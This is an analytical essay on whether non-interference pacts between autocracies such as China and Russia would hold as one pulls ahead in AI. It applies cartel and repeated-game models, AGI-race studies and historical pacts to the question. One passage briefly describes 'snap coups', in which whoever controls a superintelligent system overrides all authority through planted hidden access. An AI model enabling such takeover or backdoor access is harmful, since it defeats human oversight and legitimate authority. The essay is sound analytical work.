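# Whether non-interference pacts between autocrats would survive uneven AI progress

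## What is a non-interference pact between autocrats?

A non-interference pact between autocrats is a written or tacit agreement not to undermine one another's hold on power. An autocrat is a ruler whom voters, courts and parliaments cannot in practice remove, so the remaining threats are mostly coups, uprisings and foreign enemies who encourage either. The idea dates back at least to the 1945 charter of the League of Arab States, in which each member government pledged to respect the others' systems of government and to abstain from any action "calculated to change" them.

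Among today's great powers, China and Russia come closest to such a pact. When Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to extend their countries' 2001 friendship treaty. They also affirmed mutual non-interference in internal affairs and each country's right to choose its own social system in the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Xinhua, 2026). An analysis in China Leadership Monitor describes the principle they insist on more narrowly, as non-interference in the affairs of authoritarian states.

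Both countries also belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body whose foreign ministers restated the principle in a July 2026 declaration (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2026). Its heads of state went further in September, when their Bishkek Declaration rejected any misuse of AI to harm a state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity (Chinese text in Xinhua, *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言*, 2026). At the same summit they signed a memorandum on AI cooperation and approved an information security plan for 2026 to 2028, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). But India, an electoral democracy, is also a member, and a broad statement about sovereignty falls short of a bargain among autocrats over their own survival.

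A pact in which autocratic great powers promise to keep AI out of one another's domestic politics is hypothetical. Most recent studies of AI and great-power conflict concern the United States and China, and their findings do not automatically apply to two autocracies. One difference is publicity. Interviewed by Massari (2026) in *A Measure Short of War*, the historian Jill Kastner pointed out that democracies risk "domestic blowback" when voters learn what their government has been doing abroad. A ruler who controls the press has less reason to fear such a backlash, so two autocrats may lack a restraint that works in Washington.

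### How the pact differs from other treaties

Unlike most security treaties, a non-interference pact protects rulers. QoG's *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions*, a guide to a database of military agreements signed between 1815 and 2018, defines an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily. Under a defensive obligation, for instance, a member must give active military support when its partner is attacked. A non-interference pact requires no military support. It also need not be written down, whereas Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, treat the written form as central to an alliance agreement. Rulers themselves distinguish the two. The Chinese and Russian leaders, for example, affirmed non-interference and described their relationship as one of "non-alliance" in the same passage.

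A non-aggression treaty is closer to a non-interference pact, since both are promises to refrain, but its members renounce only the use of force against each other. A ruler could pay for an uprising in the partner's capital without breaking such a treaty. The founders of the Arab League evidently saw this gap, because they banned force between members in one article of the charter and protected systems of government in another.

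A non-interference pact restricts only what a member does to its partners, whereas arms control limits what states may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an arms control treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Each would gather its own evidence that the other was complying. Under a non-interference pact, each member is free to build whatever AI it can, so one may pull far ahead without breaking the agreement. Most of the trouble that uneven progress could cause comes from this freedom.

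Autocrats also help each other actively, which goes beyond non-interference. Mokry, writing on China's relations with other authoritarian governments, uses the term "security ties" for sustained dealings that contribute to a regime's survival, from diplomatic contacts and help with regime security to wartime support. Members of a non-interference pact need not help a partner in trouble, so long as they did not cause the trouble.

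### What a member gives up

The members renounce subversion. In their 2025 history of the practice among great powers, Kastner and the political scientist William Wohlforth define it as "hostile, unwanted action" within a rival state's borders that aims to weaken the state's authority or alter its policies, as worded in Air University Press' review of the book, *A Measure Short of War*. Oxford University Press, their publisher, defines it more briefly in *Subversion* as domestic interference to undermine or manipulate a rival. Subversion stops short of war, and its methods, as Kastner listed them for Massari, include propaganda and disinformation, support for opposition groups, bribes, election meddling, sabotage, assassination and the use of paramilitaries.

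This definition is broader than a promise to leave rulers in power. A government that bribes another country's minister to change a trade policy commits subversion even if the bribe doesn't threaten that country's ruler. Members of a pact would have to decide whether they had renounced all such meddling or only the kind that could bring down a ruler. A tacit pact would leave that question open.

The most detailed published list of what rulers have agreed not to do comes from the Gulf. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar signed an agreement in Riyadh in November 2013, which Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates also joined. In The National's English version, its first principle bars interference in other members' internal affairs, refuge for their opponents and support for "antagonistic media". In April 2014 the six foreign ministers signed a top-secret document on how to carry this out. Saudi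 Arabia registered it four years later, and the United Nations has published it as the *Riyadh Agreement* (2018).

Under the ministers' terms, each state would stop its agencies, associations and private citizens from giving opposition figures money or media support. It would refuse citizenship to other members' nationals who had demonstrably worked against their own governments, and it would share the names of opposition figures living on its soil. Media outlets that a member owned or backed would carry nothing disrespectful of another member, and the six would keep an up-to-date list of these outlets. Members would also close any academy that trained Gulf citizens to work against their governments. Foreign ministers would hear complaints in private and pass them to the rulers to decide. If a state failed to comply, the others could take whatever measures they thought appropriate to protect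 their security and stability.

The Gulf ministers concentrated on money, exiles and broadcasting. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs* (1981) has the fullest wording on coups and rebellions, and it addresses all states, including democracies. It sets out duties not to overthrow another state's government or political system, not to encourage rebellion or secession, not to train, finance or arm groups to create unrest abroad, and not to use hostile propaganda to interfere. These duties cover both covert and overt action. A pact made today would have to add cyber intrusion, meaning secretly entering a partner's computer networks to spy, leak or sabotage. In the Bishkek Declaration, the leaders did oppose threats against critical information infrastructure.

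### What a member gets in return

Each ruler receives the same restraint from the others. Exiled opponents lose their safe havens and foreign funding, hostile stations stop broadcasting, and the security services can concentrate on enemies at home. The arrangement resembles a cartel, in which firms limit output so that all of them can charge more. Each ruler gives up the gains of subverting the others as long as they do the same, so the pact can be called a regime-guarantee cartel. Like a commercial cartel, it lasts only while each member expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

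*Why Do States Cooperate Informally?* (2024), a chapter on secret agreements in Europe and the Middle East, argues that absolute monarchs are uniquely able to draw personal benefits from "secret, cartel-like cooperation". Its cases are the Austrian, Prussian and Russian monarchs of the nineteenth century, who used informal agreements to suppress unrest at home, and the kings of Iraq, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, who worked together against republican feeling around 1960. In *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, Cottiero (2024) argues that the Gulf monarchs kept an agreement against dissidents secret because an open one would have caused controversy among their own subjects and shown their readiness to flout human rights treaties. She adds that scholars find such deals hard to trace, so the published examples probably understate how common they are.

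The best evidence on how well such a pact protects a regime comes from regional organisations whose members are mostly autocracies. Debre (2025), in *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, reports that membership in a highly autocratic club, such as the Gulf Cooperation Council of six monarchies, raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. A non-interference pact alone would offer less protection, because these clubs also give members money, endorse dubious elections and occasionally send troops, as the Gulf states did to Bahrain in 2011. Most of their members are also smaller states that may have a stronger patron to call on, which great powers in a pact would not.

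Debre also found that the clubs defend regimes against democratic challenges but do not save individual leaders from their own generals. Southern African governments shielded Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe from his democratic opponents for years, then stood aside in 2017 when his party's military wing removed him and the regime was clearly going to survive. A ruler who joins a non-interference pact should expect no more protection than this, because the partners promise not to organise a coup themselves but do not promise to stop one by the ruler's own army.

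### Why AI changes the bargain

AI affects what a ruler needs from such a pact and what a partner could do by breaking it. It may make his rule safer at home. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains how a dictator might use surveillance, lie detection and new weapons to suppress resistance before it becomes a threat. The better such tools work, the less a ruler needs his partners to refrain from interfering. In the extreme case, partners can no longer topple the regime from abroad, or can no longer punish it from there.

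AI may also improve the tools of subversion. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can hack and agitate remotely and in large numbers. Secret police cannot intimidate these agents into confessing. Rulers who hand their security to AI also create a new target for attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides every existing authority, and notes that an engineer or a cyberattack could plant the hidden access that makes such a coup possible.

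Kastner argues in *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion* that autocrats are at greater risk than democracies, which would make a promise of non-interference worth more to them. She also doubts that technology changes much in the long run, since whatever helps the subverter also helps the defender. Her argument about defence is persuasive for rivals with similar technology. But if one rival has much better AI, it has both better defences and better means of attack, and the balance she describes no longer holds.

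Autocracies may advance in AI at different speeds because they differ in chips, electricity, engineers and money. A small lead might widen if AI speeds up AI research. In the extreme case, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can secure its aims against any rival and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a state that reaches superintelligence first, shuts down every other AI programme by force and makes its dominance permanent. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed. 80,000 Hours estimates a less than 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian regime will dominate much of the world and last indefinitely, though it calls its calculation highly simplified. A pact could fail long before any state gained such a lead, once one member could hurt another much more than the other could hurt it.

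### Three ways the pact could break down

Suppose two evenly matched autocratic great powers, A and B, make a non-interference pact. Each ruler knows that the other could retaliate against subversion with subversion of their own. Some years later, A's AI is well ahead of B's. A is now the leading member and B the lagging member, and the pact could break down in any of three ways.

One risk is that A, the state ahead in AI, will be tempted to interfere in B. With better tools, A could do more damage inside B than before, perhaps enough to install a friendlier ruler, and it has less to fear from B's retaliation. Kastner's reading of history suggests that this matters. She told Massari that great powers mostly confine themselves to propaganda against each other because escalation would be too damaging, but that when a large state subverts a smaller one "the gloves come off". Her examples mainly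 involve great powers and weak states, so they show the effect of a very wide gap in power but not how wide the gap must be to have that effect.

A's choice also depends on patience, which economists describe with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a ruler values the next period compared with this one. A ruler who expects to govern for decades has a discount factor close to 1 and will hesitate to give up years of quiet for one successful plot, while one who is ill or expects a coup soon has a lower discount factor and may take the immediate gain.

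The pact could also fail through undetected cheating by either side. Economists call such conduct hidden action, because partners cannot observe it directly and must infer it from uncertain signs. Suppose forged recordings of B's generals begin to circulate and a ministry's network goes down. The cause may be A, domestic opponents, a third country or a careless technician. If B ignores the episode, A learns that cheating is safe, but if B retaliates and A was innocent, B has broken the pact itself.

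The laggard can fear the leader even when nobody cheats. Even if A has kept every promise and B believes that it has, B's ruler may expect that in five years A will be able to remove him at will, and he cannot know who will govern A by then or what that person will want. A's assurances do not help much because, as Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states answer to no higher authority and so cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

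Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. B may then take preventive action, such as sabotaging A's data centres or backing a faction in A's army, before the balance gets worse. The fear also makes the problem of hidden action worse, because a ruler who already dreads A's next generation of AI will be quick to blame A for a network failure.

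## When does each ruler gain more by keeping the pact than by breaking it?

A ruler who considers breaking the pact weighs the gain from one plot against the years of non-interference he would lose. Economists who study cartels model this kind of choice as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. Suppose for now that the pact has only two members and that each always notices a breach.

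### The condition for keeping the pact

Three payoffs describe a ruler's position, in arbitrary units of whatever he values, chiefly his security in office. While both sides keep the pact, he receives c in each period, where a period is the time his partner needs to respond to a breach. If he breaks the pact, he receives d for one period, because his partner is still holding back, and then p in each later period, when the two regimes subvert each other. Cheating brings the most in the short run and mutual subversion is worse than mutual restraint, so d > c > p.

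Later payoffs count for less, and the discount factor δ measures how much less. A payoff of c in every period is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Breaking the pact is worth d now and p in every later period. The ruler therefore keeps the pact if

c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The top of the fraction is what he gains by cheating for one period, and the bottom is how much his payoff drops when that period ends and the fighting starts.

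If c = 10, d = 16 and p = 4 for both rulers, the threshold discount factor is 6/12, or 0.5. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 values keeping the pact at 100 and breaking it at 52, so he has no reason to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.4, the values are about 17 and 19, so he cheats.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, derives the same threshold for two identical firms that collude tacitly, meaning they keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In its example, each firm earns half the monopoly profit while they collude. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole monopoly profit for one period, and the price war that follows leaves both with nothing.

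They add that retaliation deters cheating only if the victim would want to carry it out. This condition is easy to meet between equals, since a ruler already under attack usually does better by hitting back than by doing nothing. It is harder to meet for a weak ruler whose retaliation would provoke something worse.

A slower response from B would also make breaking the pact more attractive, because A would collect 16 in each period B took to organise its response. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pact would survive a delay of six periods but not seven.

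Satisfying the condition makes a pact possible but doesn't guarantee one. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory identifies the outcomes that firms could sustain but is little help in predicting which of them will emerge. Two rulers who would both gain from restraint may still subvert each other because neither expects the other to hold back.

### When one member pulls ahead

Now suppose A takes a large lead in AI. Its one-period payoff from cheating rises to 30 and, because B can barely retaliate, its payoff after the collapse rises from 4 to 9. The threshold discount factor becomes 20/21, or about 0.95. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9, who had no reason to cheat when the two were equal, now values keeping the pact at 100 and breaking it at 111.

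The table separates the two effects and adds two further cases. All the payoffs are illustrative.

| Ruler's position | c | d | p | Lowest discount factor at which he keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Leader, larger gain from cheating only | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Leader, weaker retaliation only | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.86 |
| Leader, both | 10 | 30 | 9 | 0.95 |
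| Leader, both, but the partner also retaliates through trade | 10 | 30 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Lagging member | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.18 |

In this example, the lagging ruler's weaker retaliation undermines the pact more than the leader's larger gain from cheating does. If p rose to equal c, the leader would lose nothing when the pact collapsed, so however patient he was, he would not keep it. The lagging ruler has little to gain from cheating and much to lose, so he would keep the pact even if he were fairly impatient, unless he feared what the leader would do later.

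The row on trade matters because great powers can also hurt each other without AI. If B could close a pipeline, withhold minerals or stir up trouble on a border, A's payoff after a collapse might be 5 instead of 9, and a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 would again keep the pact. Economists find a similar effect among companies, which collude more easily when they compete in several markets. A lead in AI therefore endangers the pact most when the ruler who holds it is also safe from every other kind of retaliation.

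Ivaldi and colleagues reach similar conclusions about unequal firms. In one of their models, two firms split a market equally, but one has lower costs. The low-cost firm has less to fear from a price war because it can still profit at a price its rival cannot match. If its cost advantage equals a quarter of its profit margin, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the advantage exceeds half the margin, the low-cost firm earns more in a price war than by colluding, and an equal split becomes impossible.

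Another of their models, in which firms can produce only a limited amount, is closer to a difference in the means of subversion. The threshold is 0.67 when the smaller firm has half the larger one's capacity and 0.8 when it has a quarter. This pattern holds only while the smaller firm cannot supply the whole market by itself. Once it can, its threat of retaliation is at its maximum, and the larger firm's extra capacity no longer gives it a special advantage. By analogy, a lagging member would need only enough means of subversion to do the leader serious harm, not AI as good as the leader's.

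### Paying the leader to stay

Giving the stronger firm a larger share of the market can help stabilize an unequal cartel. In the low-cost example, the best division lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.57, which is still above the 0.5 that equal firms need. The stronger firm's share can grow only so far, because the weaker firm will start to cheat if its own share falls too low.

The same fix works in the example of A and B. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's ruler will keep the pact if it gives him at least 11.1 a period instead of 10. If B transfers the extra 1.1, its own payoff falls to 8.9, still well above the 1 it would get after a collapse. B might provide this through cheap energy or diplomatic support, or by expelling A's exiles while A continues to shelter some of B's. Supplying electricity or chips would be risky, though, because it could widen the lead that made the transfer necessary.

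Ivaldi and colleagues doubt that firms can arrange such transfers without an explicit agreement, and evidence on actual collusion fits their view. The economist Stephen Davies and a co-author found that the European Commission's concerns about tacit collusion after mergers were apparently limited to pairs of firms of fairly similar size. Laboratory experiments were consistent with this. By contrast, prosecuted cartels, whose members had talked and made agreements, averaged six firms, often of considerably different sizes. Davies and his co-author warn that this comparison is indirect, but it suggests that two equally strong rulers could rely on a tacit understanding, while an unequal pair would have to negotiate terms and revise them as the gap grew.

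### When a breakthrough may end the relationship

So far the rulers have expected their relationship to last indefinitely, but progress in AI gives them reason to doubt this. Let q be the chance in each period that a breakthrough ends the relationship regardless of what the rulers have done, for instance by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage. A ruler then discounts the next period of the pact both because it lies in the future and because it may never come, so his effective discount factor is δ(1 − q).

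A pact between evenly matched rulers with a discount factor of 0.9 survives if the chance of a breakthrough in each period is below about 44 per cent. A 30 per cent chance gives an effective discount factor of 0.63, which is high enough to sustain the pact, while a 50 per cent chance gives 0.45, which is too low. If a period lasts a year, rulers at the 44 per cent threshold expect to wait a little over two years, on average, for a breakthrough.

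An unequal pact can withstand much less risk of a breakthrough. Given the payoffs of 10, 30 and 9, even a very patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.97, would break it once that risk passed about 2 per cent a period. A risk that small would hardly matter to a pact between equals.

Ivaldi and colleagues obtain the same formula for innovative industries. In their model, one of two firms may make a discovery that drives the other out of the market. Each firm knows that the current arrangement may soon end, so it worries less about a future price war. The result is the same if an outsider makes the discovery and replaces both firms.

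Fast progress doesn't have to hurt the pact, however. Firms can collude more easily in a growing market, where tomorrow's profits are larger than today's, provided no new firms enter. If AI made subversion steadily more dangerous to both rulers, mutual restraint would also become more valuable. Suppose all payoffs grow by 20 per cent a period. In the case with a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the effective discount factor then rises from 0.45 to 0.54, which is enough to save the even pact. Progress endangers the pact when it is uneven or might suddenly end the game.

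### What RAND's models of the AI race add

The formula for q assumes that a ruler's conduct has no effect on who makes the breakthrough. This assumption is doubtful because a state that sabotages its partner's data centres may improve its own chance of coming first. Two recent publications from RAND, an American research organisation, model races in which conduct matters. Both study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

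*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or to move faster and neglect safety. Coming first is worth more than coming second. A country that speeds up while the other is cautious becomes more likely to win, but if either speeds up, both face the expected harm from a more dangerous AGI.

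Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Racing is then worth an extra 16. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both will race, whatever they expect of the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off if neither raced. If the danger lowers each payoff by 20, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual racing. The two countries then have to agree on caution, and each has to trust that the other has chosen it.

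They then let the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. When the shared cost is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if it earns about 0.7 more per round than racing. When the chance is 50 per cent, caution must earn 6 more, nine times the earlier margin. A breakthrough that is likely to come soon thus weakens restraint by shortening the period in which countries benefit from it, as in the cartel formula, and by making a head start more valuable.

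This result only partly applies to a non-interference pact, which forbids subversion but lets its members race. The shared danger that could keep two countries cautious in the RAND model would be weaker here, because reckless AI development may harm everyone, whereas a plot in B's capital mostly harms B. Abraham and colleagues also treat the two countries as identical and leave unequal payoffs to future work, so their model doesn't show how a leader and a laggard would behave.

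*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models something closer to the interference a pact would forbid, because its players can sabotage each other. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful weapons from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

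His finding about repetition is surprising because, in the standard theory of cartels, repetition makes cooperation possible. But it does so only if the victim of a breach can still retaliate later.

### When a toppled ruler cannot punish

The analogy between rulers and firms fails on retaliation. A firm that loses sales to a cheating partner is normally still in business afterwards and can start a price war. A ruler who falls to a coup cannot retaliate, and his successor may owe his position to the country that organised the coup.

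Return to the even pact, with payoffs of 10, 16 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that A can try to topple B's ruler and succeeds with probability s. Success gives A a compliant neighbour, worth 14 in every later period. Failure leads to mutual subversion, worth 4. An attempt is then worth

16 + 0.9 × [s × 140 + (1 − s) × 40] = 52 + 90s

compared with 100 for keeping the pact. A attempts the coup once s exceeds about 0.53. It does so even though B notices every attempt, because noticing is useless to a ruler who has already fallen.

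Greater patience and harsher punishment protect the pact only to a limited extent, because the threat of retaliation after a failed attempt no longer deters A's ruler once success is likely enough. Even if he valued the future as much as the present, he would break the pact once s passed 0.6. If he lost his own regime after a failed attempt, so that his later payoffs fell to zero, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.9 would be 0.67.

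*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman 2017) studies a similar problem among firms that can go bankrupt. In its model, a firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which changes over time. If no new firms can enter and the existing ones are patient, every equilibrium begins with a price war that lasts until at most one firm remains. Patience therefore makes collusion harder to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the simple cartel model, because a patient firm places more value on having the market to itself for good.

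Wiseman also finds that the possibility of new entrants can make collusion easier. This is relevant to autocrats because a country, unlike a bankrupt firm, still exists after its ruler falls. B would still have its army, its engineers and perhaps a new ruler with a grievance. If the new ruler were only as cooperative as the old one, toppling B's ruler would be worth 10 a period to A instead of 14, and A would need an 89 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If every successor resumed hostilities, A would gain nothing by toppling B's ruler. The pact is therefore in most danger when A can both remove B's ruler and control who replaces him.

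In Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda's (2015) model of two firms, the usual threat to return to ordinary competition can fail to sustain collusion, because one firm may prefer to ruin the other. Collusion remains possible at levels of output where neither firm could bankrupt its rival without going bankrupt itself. The equivalent for two autocrats is a situation in which trying to bring down one regime would probably bring down both. Uneven AI progress could end that situation if it allowed one ruler to protect himself much better than the other.

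### How long real cartels last

These models show what could happen, but their numbers are invented. Evidence on real cartels gives some idea of how long collusion lasts in practice. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a large body of research on private price-fixing agreements. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples, and was typically about five years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades. Railway cartels in the American Midwest survived for less than two years on average, while the diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

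Cheating ended cartels less often than the theory might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels most often failed because outsiders entered the market or because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. Successful cartels developed ways to monitor members and adjust the agreement. In several industries, early cartels were short-lived but later ones lasted longer, apparently because the firms had learned from their failures.

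Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. Government action against the cartels ended almost 80 per cent of them. Only six broke up mainly because of cheating, although many others tolerated some cheating for as long as they lasted.

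Antitrust enforcement was the most common reason the cartels in this sample ended. Rulers have no antitrust authority above them, so a non-interference pact might last longer. But prosecutors rarely learn of cartels that collapse within months, so the average duration of convicted cartels is probably longer than that of cartels in general.

Some of the cases resemble uneven AI progress more closely than the averages do. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after Chinese producers outside it increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. The American company Monsanto refused to join a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, because it had a new liquid product and expected, correctly, that it could compete without a cartel. The cartel soon had little effect on prices. One of its members, Rhône-Poulenc, then reported it to the authorities in return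 for leniency, but kept quiet about another cartel that was still profitable. A state with a promising new technology might see no reason to bind itself, and its partners might abandon a pact that no longer protected them.

About a third of the cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since cartels in trouble have more reason to retaliate. Still, the two findings support paying an unequal partner to stay in a pact rather than relying on threats.

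The study also found that cartels were less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy. Such a firm has little future profit to protect, and economic theory suggests that stronger rivals may prefer to push it out of the market sooner. Similarly, the partners of an ailing or embattled autocrat could not count on him to keep the pact and might prefer to deal with his successor.

The evidence on inequality is mixed. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow noted that one large member can be hard to discipline but can also hold a cartel together by enforcing the rules or by cutting its own output when demand is weak. Economists have described Saudi Arabia's role in OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, this way. A leading member might uphold a non-interference pact if it valued stable neighbours more than obedient ones. Both studies exclude OPEC and other state-run cartels from their data because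 governments pursue political influence and national stability as well as profit. Rulers in a pact would too, so the figures for private cartels are only a rough guide.

### Collusion between superpowers

The Cold War offers a closer comparison. In a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, Coe and Vaynman identified two motives. Each superpower wanted to share the burden of enforcement, and each wanted to avoid being exploited by the other, which could happen if it restrained its allies while the other let its own allies arm.

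Coe and Vaynman tested this theory against the historical record, using recent scholarship and a modest number of archival documents. They found that collusion worked only because most other states complied voluntarily as part of a wider bargain. A country was more willing to give up nuclear weapons if it expected the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting them. They also disputed the view that the nonproliferation regime had achieved little, noting that few countries had acquired the bomb.

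The case shows that bitter rivals can restrain themselves for a long time when each gains from the other's restraint. It differs from a non-interference pact between autocrats because one superpower was a democracy. The two were also working together to keep weapons from spreading to third countries, and they made no promise to protect each other's governments.

One of the reviewers, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, questioned Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the cooperation. They had linked it to France's policies towards NATO and to the split between China and the Soviet Union. Nuti gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the Soviet Union gradually reaching strategic parity. He argued that once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, both had to accept the existing order and find a way to stabilise Europe.

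If Nuti is right that equality brought the superpowers together, the case is discouraging for a pact whose members are drifting apart in AI. Yet the nonproliferation regime survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, which dramatically changed the superpowers' relative power. A likely reason is that the United States still benefited when other countries stayed without nuclear weapons, however weak Russia had become. The leading member of a non-interference pact would have no such continuing benefit. In return for its restraint, it gets freedom from its partner's subversion, which is worth less as the partner falls behind.

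## Can a member undermine a partner without being caught?

A ruler who plots against a partner will try to hide it, so the partner may not notice every breach. The ruler may hide subversion itself, such as funding a faction in the partner's army, which breaks the pact. He may also hide progress in AI, which the pact allows but which could later make subversion safe. A partner who discovers a plot can retaliate, but he may not realize that a hidden AI lead has made his threats ineffective.

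### How much detection a pact needs

Let m be the chance that B discovers A's cheating in the period when it happens. By cheating once, A's ruler gains d − c. If B finds out, he receives p instead of c in every later period, which costs him δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) at today's value. He therefore keeps the pact if

d − c ≤ δm(c − p)/(1 − δ)

When discovery is certain, m equals 1 and this is the ordinary condition for a cartel.

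If two evenly matched rulers have payoffs of 10, 16 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, each gains 6 by cheating and loses 54 if he is caught, so an 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter him. Patient equals can therefore sustain a pact even with fairly poor intelligence on each other. A leader with payoffs of 10, 30 and 9 gains 20 by cheating and loses only 9 if he is caught, so he would cheat even if he were certain that his partner would find out.

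The table applies the formula to the same illustrative positions as before, with a discount factor of 0.9 throughout.

| Ruler's position | Gain from cheating once | Cost of discovery | Lowest chance of discovery that deters him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 6 | 54 | 11% |
| Leader, larger gain from cheating only | 20 | 54 | 37% |
| Leader, weaker retaliation only | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Leader, both | 20 | 9 | None is high enough |
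| Leader, both, but the partner also retaliates through trade | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| Lagging member | 2 | 81 | 2.5% |

Even if B can retaliate through trade, it has to catch A almost half the time, using worse AI than A uses to hide. A, which has the better AI, needs only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching B.

The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that enforcing a collusive agreement consists basically of detecting secret price cuts, because rivals match a cut once they know about it and the cheat loses its advantage. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to keep its prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating is less tempting, or confine the agreement to areas it can police. Rulers with poor intelligence on each other could likewise ban only acts that are hard to conceal, such as hostile broadcasts and giving refuge to exiles.

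Stigler also showed why many small violations are riskier than one. If a rival has a chance x of hearing about any single price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n cuts is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. When x is 1 per cent, the rival has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of a hundred cuts, and is almost certain to hear about at least one of a thousand. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold better against small buyers than against large ones, since a firm can win a large buyer with a single secret offer.

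The same arithmetic applies to subversion. If each operation has a 1 per cent chance of coming to light, a dozen in one period raise the combined chance of exposure above the 11 per cent that deters an evenly matched ruler. A pact would thus protect a regime better against broad campaigns, which leave many traces, than against a plot that depends on one or two well-placed people, even though the small plot may be the one that removes the ruler.

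### When bad luck looks like cheating

In Stigler's model, firms rarely see a rival's secret price, but they notice when customers leave for a particular rival. Customers also move for ordinary reasons, so a firm becomes suspicious only when its losses are unusually large. In his example of two sellers and 20 buyers, 95 per cent of whom normally stay with their supplier, a cheat can raise its sales by 6.9 per cent before the other firm suspects it. With 400 buyers, the figure is 1.5 per cent, because chance movements largely cancel out in a big market.

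*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. If the game is fair, with a 30 per cent chance of losing each round, a result at least that bad occurs about 8 per cent of the time. The chance of losing at least 40 rounds out of 100 is 2 per cent, and losing 400 out of 1,000 practically never happens by chance, so a player who keeps going will eventually know whether the die is loaded.

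Rulers cannot play a thousand rounds. Mutinies, leaks and network failures are rare, and the possible causes differ from one event to the next. B must often decide whether to blame A based on one or two events, and there may be no more rounds after that.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive when firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming collusion. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns extra profit now but makes a return to competition more likely, and in equilibrium the extra profit equals the expected loss.

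In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still occur whenever demand is weak enough. Each firm knows that its rivals haven't cheated but joins the price war anyway, because firms would profit from cheating if low prices went unpunished. A cartel that seems to collapse repeatedly may therefore be working. Green and Porter give an example in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s.

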